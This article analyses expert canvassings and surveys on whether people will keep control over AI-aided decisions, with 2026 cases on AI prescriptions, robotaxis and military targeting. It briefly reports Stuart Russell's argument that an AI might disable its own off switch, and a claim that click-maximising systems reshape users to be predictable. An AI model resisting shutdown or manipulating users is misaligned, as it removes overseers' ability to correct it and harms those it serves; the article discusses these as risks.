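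Marcus Foth questioned whether individual control is worth protecting and offered a thought experiment in which people give up some of it in favor of collective control. He argued that humanity's worst problems come from a failure to turn shared knowledge into shared action. He blamed this partly on the high value placed on individual control, because people always put their own comfort and convenience ahead of the planet. His model was the "relational ethos" of many Indigenous peoples, who learned over thousands of years to act as a strong collective. He wanted technology to help give a voice to people and other living things that have none, but he was not proposing to hand control to machines. He didn't say who would speak for the collective, and Matias's question about which humans are in control applies to a collective too.

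Maggie Jackson, a journalist and social critic, was more worried about the machines. She drew on Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who argues that the standard way of building AI is dangerous. Developers give a system a fixed objective, which it pursues by any means it can find. But people can't state completely what they want, so a capable system may do harm in pursuing the objective it was given. It may even disable its own off switch, because it can't achieve the objective if someone turns it off.

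Jackson applied this to social media. A system designed to get as many clicks as possible can learn what users like or change users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Nothing in that objective favors the first method. Jackson thought the result could be "enfeeblement," in which people depend on powerful devices and no longer care about the imbalance. The mechanism is real, and it can operate without anyone wanting users to become more predictable. Jackson stated as a fact that today's platforms already reshape their users this way, but her argument shows only that they have a reason to. People also still choose the objective, as the company in her example did when it chose to maximize clicks.

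David Barnhizer, an emeritus law professor, is the clearest exception to the pattern. Citing other futurists, he wrote that increasingly aware AI systems might subordinate humans, possibly by 2035 but more likely 15 or 20 years later. Even he expected that a small group of people would first use AI to "lord it over" everyone else.

### Perrault's rule

Raymond Perrault, who directed the AI center at the research institute SRI International for almost 30 years, said people should keep more control over decisions where an AI system is more likely to make mistakes and where those mistakes would do more damage.

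| Area | What Perrault expected |
|---|---|
| Major personal decisions | No full automation, but better support for choices about education and work |
| Money | Much more delegation of simple investments, but AI will never decide which house to buy |
| Health care | More AI support, but never complete automation of life-and-death decisions |
| Transportation | No self-driving cars at scale, except in controlled conditions, until AI is highly reliable |
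| Government | Automating tax collection would save money and be fairer, but politics will prevent it for at least 15 years |
| National security | More use of AI, which must stay under human control, certainly in attacks |

The rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify how good the humans must be or which of them should be in control. A machine that sometimes makes serious mistakes may still make fewer than the person it replaces. Three cases from 2026 test the rule on both points.

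### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah let an AI system from Nolla Health, a New York company, write patients' first acne prescriptions. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a report for Becker's Hospital Review. The pilot covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and the company refers severe cases to a human doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

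Doctors' control over the AI system loosens in three stages, according to the company's account in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two doctors must independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews each one afterward, at least weekly. After that, doctors check a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates. To advance between stages, the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

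This is very close to Perrault's rule. The consequences of a mistake are small, and doctors give up control only as evidence of reliability builds. But the first stage will provide little evidence. If the treatment seriously harmed 1 patient in 100, there would still be about a 37% chance that none of the first 100 patients would be seriously harmed. A larger group would be much more likely to reveal the problem, but by then doctors would be checking prescriptions only after patients had received them.

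The patient decides whether to use the app and can message a doctor at any time, while the company and the state decide what the app may prescribe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also gives Davies part of what he wanted, because it makes the company responsible for monitoring the system and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm the system causes. The agreement lasts 12 months and includes a statement that it is not an endorsement by the state. The first two stages must last at least 12 weeks in total, so a pilot that began on the day of the announcement, 5 October, could not reach its third stage before 28 December. It is therefore too early to know how safe the system is with little supervision.

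### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo's record is harder to reconcile with Perrault's doubts. By November 2026 its driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Most people would not call city streets controlled conditions, so either Perrault's doubts were mistaken or the cars have become highly reliable. The crash figures suggest that the cars have become highly reliable. If so, putting human drivers back in control because crashes are so serious would probably cause more crashes.

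On 11 November, however, California barred the cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt and no cars collided, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The passenger chooses the destination and Waymo's software drives, but the state showed that it could override the whole fleet, a substantial form of human control that passengers don't have. The overall crash figure doesn't show how safe the cars were on freeways, and it is unclear from this episode whether a passenger could have stopped a car that was heading into the closure.

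### Maven and the war in Iran

Cascio wrote his scenarios with military decisions in mind. In the first, he warned, officers would make the choice but might see only part of reality, and so choose differently. In the second, people would hope that machines were more level-headed than humans. In the third, AI could give the few people in charge either narrowed information or wise counsel, and Cascio thought narrowed information was more likely.

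The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 may be an example. Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is one target every 86 seconds on average, but several teams may have worked at once, so people may have spent longer than that on each target. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

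These explanations point to different failures of control. If officers approved the strike because the system showed them only old information, that is Cascio's first scenario. If they went ahead despite a warning, they had the information to stop and didn't use it. If people had failed to update the records, the same mistake could have happened without AI. Perrault had hoped that AI surveillance, with appropriate controls, would reduce the number of mistaken drone attacks. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public still doesn't know what the people who approved the strike saw, or whether Maven helped choose the school.

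## How the report was received and how other studies compare

In the report's subtitle, Anderson and Rainie wrote that experts "are split" about how much control people will keep over essential decisions, but "agree" that powerful companies and governments will expand AI's role in daily life in useful ways. The claim of agreement may be a fair reading of the written answers, but the experts didn't vote on it, so readers can check only the split against a number.

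The subtitle also differs slightly between the two institutions. In Pew's version, many respondents worry that these systems "will diminish" people's ability to control their choices. On Elon's page for the report, Anderson and Rainie wrote that the systems "are diminishing" it. The vote was about 2035, so someone who saw only Elon's version could easily mistake the result for a finding about the present, although many respondents in 2022 thought people were already losing control.

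Some later research, including the study of spreadsheet agents by Sabouri and colleagues, cites the report as background. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, including the loss of human agency. Their 54 references include a forecasting tournament and a survey of AI authors, but not the Pew and Elon report. The omission is understandable because they wanted to compare the size of risks, and a yes-no vote without probabilities does little to help with that.

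### Other canvassings in the series

In the 2018 canvassing, which Pew and Elon published as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, 63% of respondents expected most people to be better off by 2030. Comparing this with the 44% who expected human control in the 2022 canvassing doesn't show that experts had become less hopeful, because the two questions measured different things. People can be better off with less control, as a passenger in a safe driverless car may be, so someone could have been hopeful in 2018 and answered no in 2022 without changing their mind.

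In January 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center, which now runs the series without Pew, asked hundreds of technology experts how much AI would change human capacities and behavior by 2035. A significant majority predicted "deep and meaningful" change. Many of those who wrote essays worried about AI's effects on people's sense of purpose and on how they think, feel and relate to one another, while some hoped that it would improve people's curiosity, creativity and decision-making. The majority's answer is compatible with either a yes or a no to the 2022 question, because it concerns the size of the change and not its direction. The hope about decision-making is also compatible with both, since AI could help people make better decisions while leaving them fewer to make.

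### The 2026 canvassing and its own 56%

Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026) presents the center's latest canvassing of experts. Its most quotable figure is 56%, the same as in the 2023 report. The two figures measure different things, so the match is coincidental and does not replicate the earlier finding.

| | 2022 canvassing | 2026 canvassing |
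|---|---|---|
| Invited | More than 10,000 | More than 4,000 |
| Responded | 540 | 386, with about 330 to 360 per question |
| Dates | 29 June to 8 August 2022 | 26 December 2025 to 12 February 2026 |
| Share in North America, among those who gave a location | 73% | 62% |
| Subject | Whether AI will be designed to let people easily control most tech-aided decisions | How much of human activity and decisions AI will "influence, guide or control" |
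| Time frame | By 2035 | Whenever the respondent expects AI to play a significantly larger role |
| Possible answers | Yes or no | Six levels, from nearly all to none, plus "not sure" |
| What the 56% chose | No | Nearly all (19%) or most (37%) |

The important difference is that the 2022 question asked about control and the 2026 question asked about influence. Jane Gould's car navigation influenced every turn of the family's trip to England, but Gould chose the destination and could ignore the directions. Someone who expects all of life to work like that in 2035 should answer yes to the 2022 question, because people stay in control, and "nearly all" to the 2026 question, because AI influences nearly everything.

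The opposite combination also makes sense. Someone might expect AI to affect only a minority of human activities, such as lending, hiring and insurance, but expect people to have no way of challenging it there. That person could answer no in 2022, when the question covered only decisions that technology helps with, and "some but not a majority" in 2026. We can therefore infer very little about a person's answer to one question from their answer to the other.

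The pool of invitees also differed. According to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* (2026), the organizers added 2,000 of the invitees to their list in the second half of 2025. They looked for AI executives, researchers and critics, and for scholars of resilience in fields such as psychology, anthropology and law. About half of the invitees came from earlier studies. The organizers again encouraged people to share the link, and describe the canvassing as "non-scientific" and based on a non-random sample.

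The time frames are closer than they look, because 82% of respondents expected AI's larger role to arrive within ten years, or by about early 2036. Another 13% expected it in 10 to 20 years. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% expected AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all of human activity within a decade (82 + 56 − 100). The published totals don't show how the answers overlap, so the true share could be as high as 56%.

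The 2026 question improves on the earlier one by offering more than two answers. "About half", which 24% of respondents chose, might have suited people like Brad Templeton, who wanted to answer "both" in 2022. Only 2% chose "not sure". But "influence, guide or control" combines three very different powers in one answer, so a respondent who expects gentle advice everywhere is counted with one who expects machines to give orders.

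The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) rightly keeps all three verbs when it reports the 56% in its executive summary, but it misreports some other results. It says 13% expected AI's larger role in 20 to 30 years, when the option they chose was 10 to 20 years. It also says 33% expected people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI's influence and 31% expected the reverse. The figures in the full results are 31% and 32%, so satisfaction has no lead. These errors are minor, but many readers will see only the summary.

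### What the 2026 respondents wrote

The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that the experts worried most about the loss of human agency. The center based this on its reading of the essays, since respondents were not asked to rank their worries. Their reasons for worrying overlap a good deal with those from 2022. Essayists wrote that people defer to AI when they should use their own judgment, and that opaque systems prevent people from contesting decisions about loans, jobs and health care.

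Some people, including Marc Rotenberg, took part both times. In 2022, he predicted that laws would shut down AI systems that fell short on human oversight. In 2026, he wrote that individuals can't realistically find the errors in complex systems by themselves, and that they need courts, regulators and ombudspersons to make a challenge effective. That support would address Andrew Nachison's worry about transparency without power better than a right to an explanation would, though it gives more control to the institutions than to the applicant they act for.

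The canvassing also included a question about how resilient people would be in adjusting to AI's role. Of the respondents, 53% expected most people to be very or somewhat resilient, while 45% expected them to be a little resilient or not at all. The center notes that many essayists expected people to accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need for resilience. Mark Schaefer, a marketing strategist, wrote that people may not need resilience to be happy and "will simply need to comply." People would also have little need for resilience in Jamais Cascio's second scenario, in which they know they aren't in control and prefer it. Respondents who expected people to adjust well may therefore not have expected them to keep control.

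A few respondents feared outcomes much worse than passivity, including human extinction. Mikhail Samin, a co-founder of the AI Governance and Safety Institute, wrote, "I expect AI's likely impact on people to be that people stop existing." David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, argued that reducing extinction risk should come first, because no other resilience effort matters if humanity is gone. Nisan Stiennon, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that the methods for making AI systems follow the aims of the people they are supposed to serve don't fully work. Stiennon thought developers would probably not fix this before AI was powerful enough to be involved in every decision on Earth.

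The 2022 essayists mostly feared other people's use of AI. Stiennon's argument is different because it applies even when the user is well-meaning and legally entitled to be in charge, since an override is useful only if the system obeys it. Still, Samin, Krueger and Stiennon are three of the 249 people who wrote at least a sentence or two, and the organizers had deliberately invited AI's critics. Their essays show that the canvassing reached people with these fears, but they don't show that the fears had become common among experts.

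Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, objected to the premise, writing that talk of an imperative to adapt implies that AI is inevitable and not subject to political and democratic decisions about its costs and benefits. The essay prompt let respondents explain why AI might not become more significant, and it mentioned resisting the change as well as embracing it. But most of the prompt was about how people should cope, so it is open to danah boyd's earlier complaint about ignoring who has power over whom.

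Another difference from 2022 is that some respondents had help from AI. Of the 197 essay writers who answered a question about it, 19% said they had used a language model somewhat and 7% said it had made a significant difference to their response. The organizers also asked language models to suggest the main themes in the essays, though they say the models made no substantial contribution.

### A study that asked for probabilities

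Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Between September and November 2025, their panel rated risks over the five years to 2030. Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included university researchers, government policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risk at financial companies.

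Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, and 127 of them claimed expertise in "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition of this risk covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. Either could leave people feeling disempowered, less able to shape a fulfilling life or "cognitively enfeebled". This is clearer than anything Pew and Elon gave their respondents, but it counts voluntary delegation as a loss. David Weinberger might have objected, because he thought that handing over a decision could be a proper use of autonomy.

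For each risk, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked experts how likely each of five levels of harm was, from negligible to catastrophic. Unlike the 2022 voters, the experts could show how confident they were, by dividing 100 points among the levels. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody takes further measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and organizations make practical, cost-effective efforts.

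Loss of agency was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, which puts it at or below 3.44 on a scale of 1 to 5. It was also outside the top five when all 272 experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues found that, with practical efforts in place, every risk had at least a 5% average probability of catastrophic harm, but only five exceeded 10%. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its average probability was between about 5% and 10%.

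That is still high for a catastrophe within five years, but it is unclear what the catastrophe would be. The scale defined severity by ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, violations of rights and damage to democracy, but not the loss of agency itself. People might let AI choose their homes, jobs and friends until they could no longer choose for themselves, without anyone dying, losing money or losing a legal right. Many of the 2022 respondents would call this a serious loss of control, yet it would score near the bottom of the scale.

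In their comments, the experts described loss of agency in terms of other kinds of harm. One cited uses of AI that had already cost people more than $10,000, and another cited suicides linked to daily reliance on AI for emotional support. A third expected AI agents to form a system so complex and necessary that people couldn't just turn it off, and thought the best chance to prevent this might fall within the next five years. On that view, much of the harm could come after the study's period ends in 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may suit security threats better than gradual social change.

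The Delphi study also separates two fears that the 2022 question combined. Seth Finkelstein and Paul Saffo worried mainly that a few people would use AI to control everyone else, which is closer to the study's category of "power centralization" than to loss of agency. Power centralization made the top five, with an average severity of 3.47. The experts gave it an 18% chance of catastrophic harm if nobody takes further measures, and 11% with practical efforts. Because the panel rated one of the 2022 pessimists' main worries near the top under another category, its modest rating for loss of agency doesn't show that it would have dismissed them.

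The two studies agree more directly on incentives. For nearly all the risks, the Delphi experts judged AI users and people affected by AI decisions the most vulnerable, and general-purpose AI developers and governments among the most responsible for acting. Saeri and colleagues argue that competition gives developers reasons not to act on that responsibility without outside pressure. Gary Marchionini had made a similar point about companies giving up control without regulation. But the Delphi experts did not all agree on whom to blame for the loss of agency. One held users primarily responsible, reasoning that everything depends on their judgment when they delegate. Another raised the rating for general-purpose developers to "primarily responsible", reasoning that their designs determine how much autonomy people have left.

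The Delphi percentages also need to be read with caution, because some experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. The Delphi study has better questions than the 2022 canvassing, but neither used a random sample of experts.

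### What American adults expect

The Imagining the Digital Future Center has also polled the American public. In July 2025, it asked US adults how AI would affect 12 human capacities, including agency, over the next decade, and reported that people expected more harm than good for all 12. In a 2026 survey, nearly two-thirds of US adults said AI was likely to undermine people's sense of purpose, agency and thinking. Daily users of AI nevertheless said they were satisfied with how useful it was, which fits the 2022 argument that people will give up control for convenience.

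The center's May 2026 survey comes closer to measuring what people do. It found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI language models. Some of these users seek advice on important life issues, and some have come to rely on the tools. People who ask for advice can still make their own decisions, but the finding weakens Steven Sloman's expectation that people will use AI mainly for routine questions and keep the unusual ones for themselves.

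None of these studies repeated the 2022 question, so they can't show whether experts have become more or less hopeful about human control. The difference between the nearly two-thirds of adults in 2026 and the 56% of respondents in 2022 is easily misread as a gap between the public and experts. The adults judged AI's effect on purpose and thinking as well as agency, while the experts predicted how companies would design their products. The 2025 and 2026 surveys do suggest that worry about agency extends well beyond the people who answer expert canvassings.
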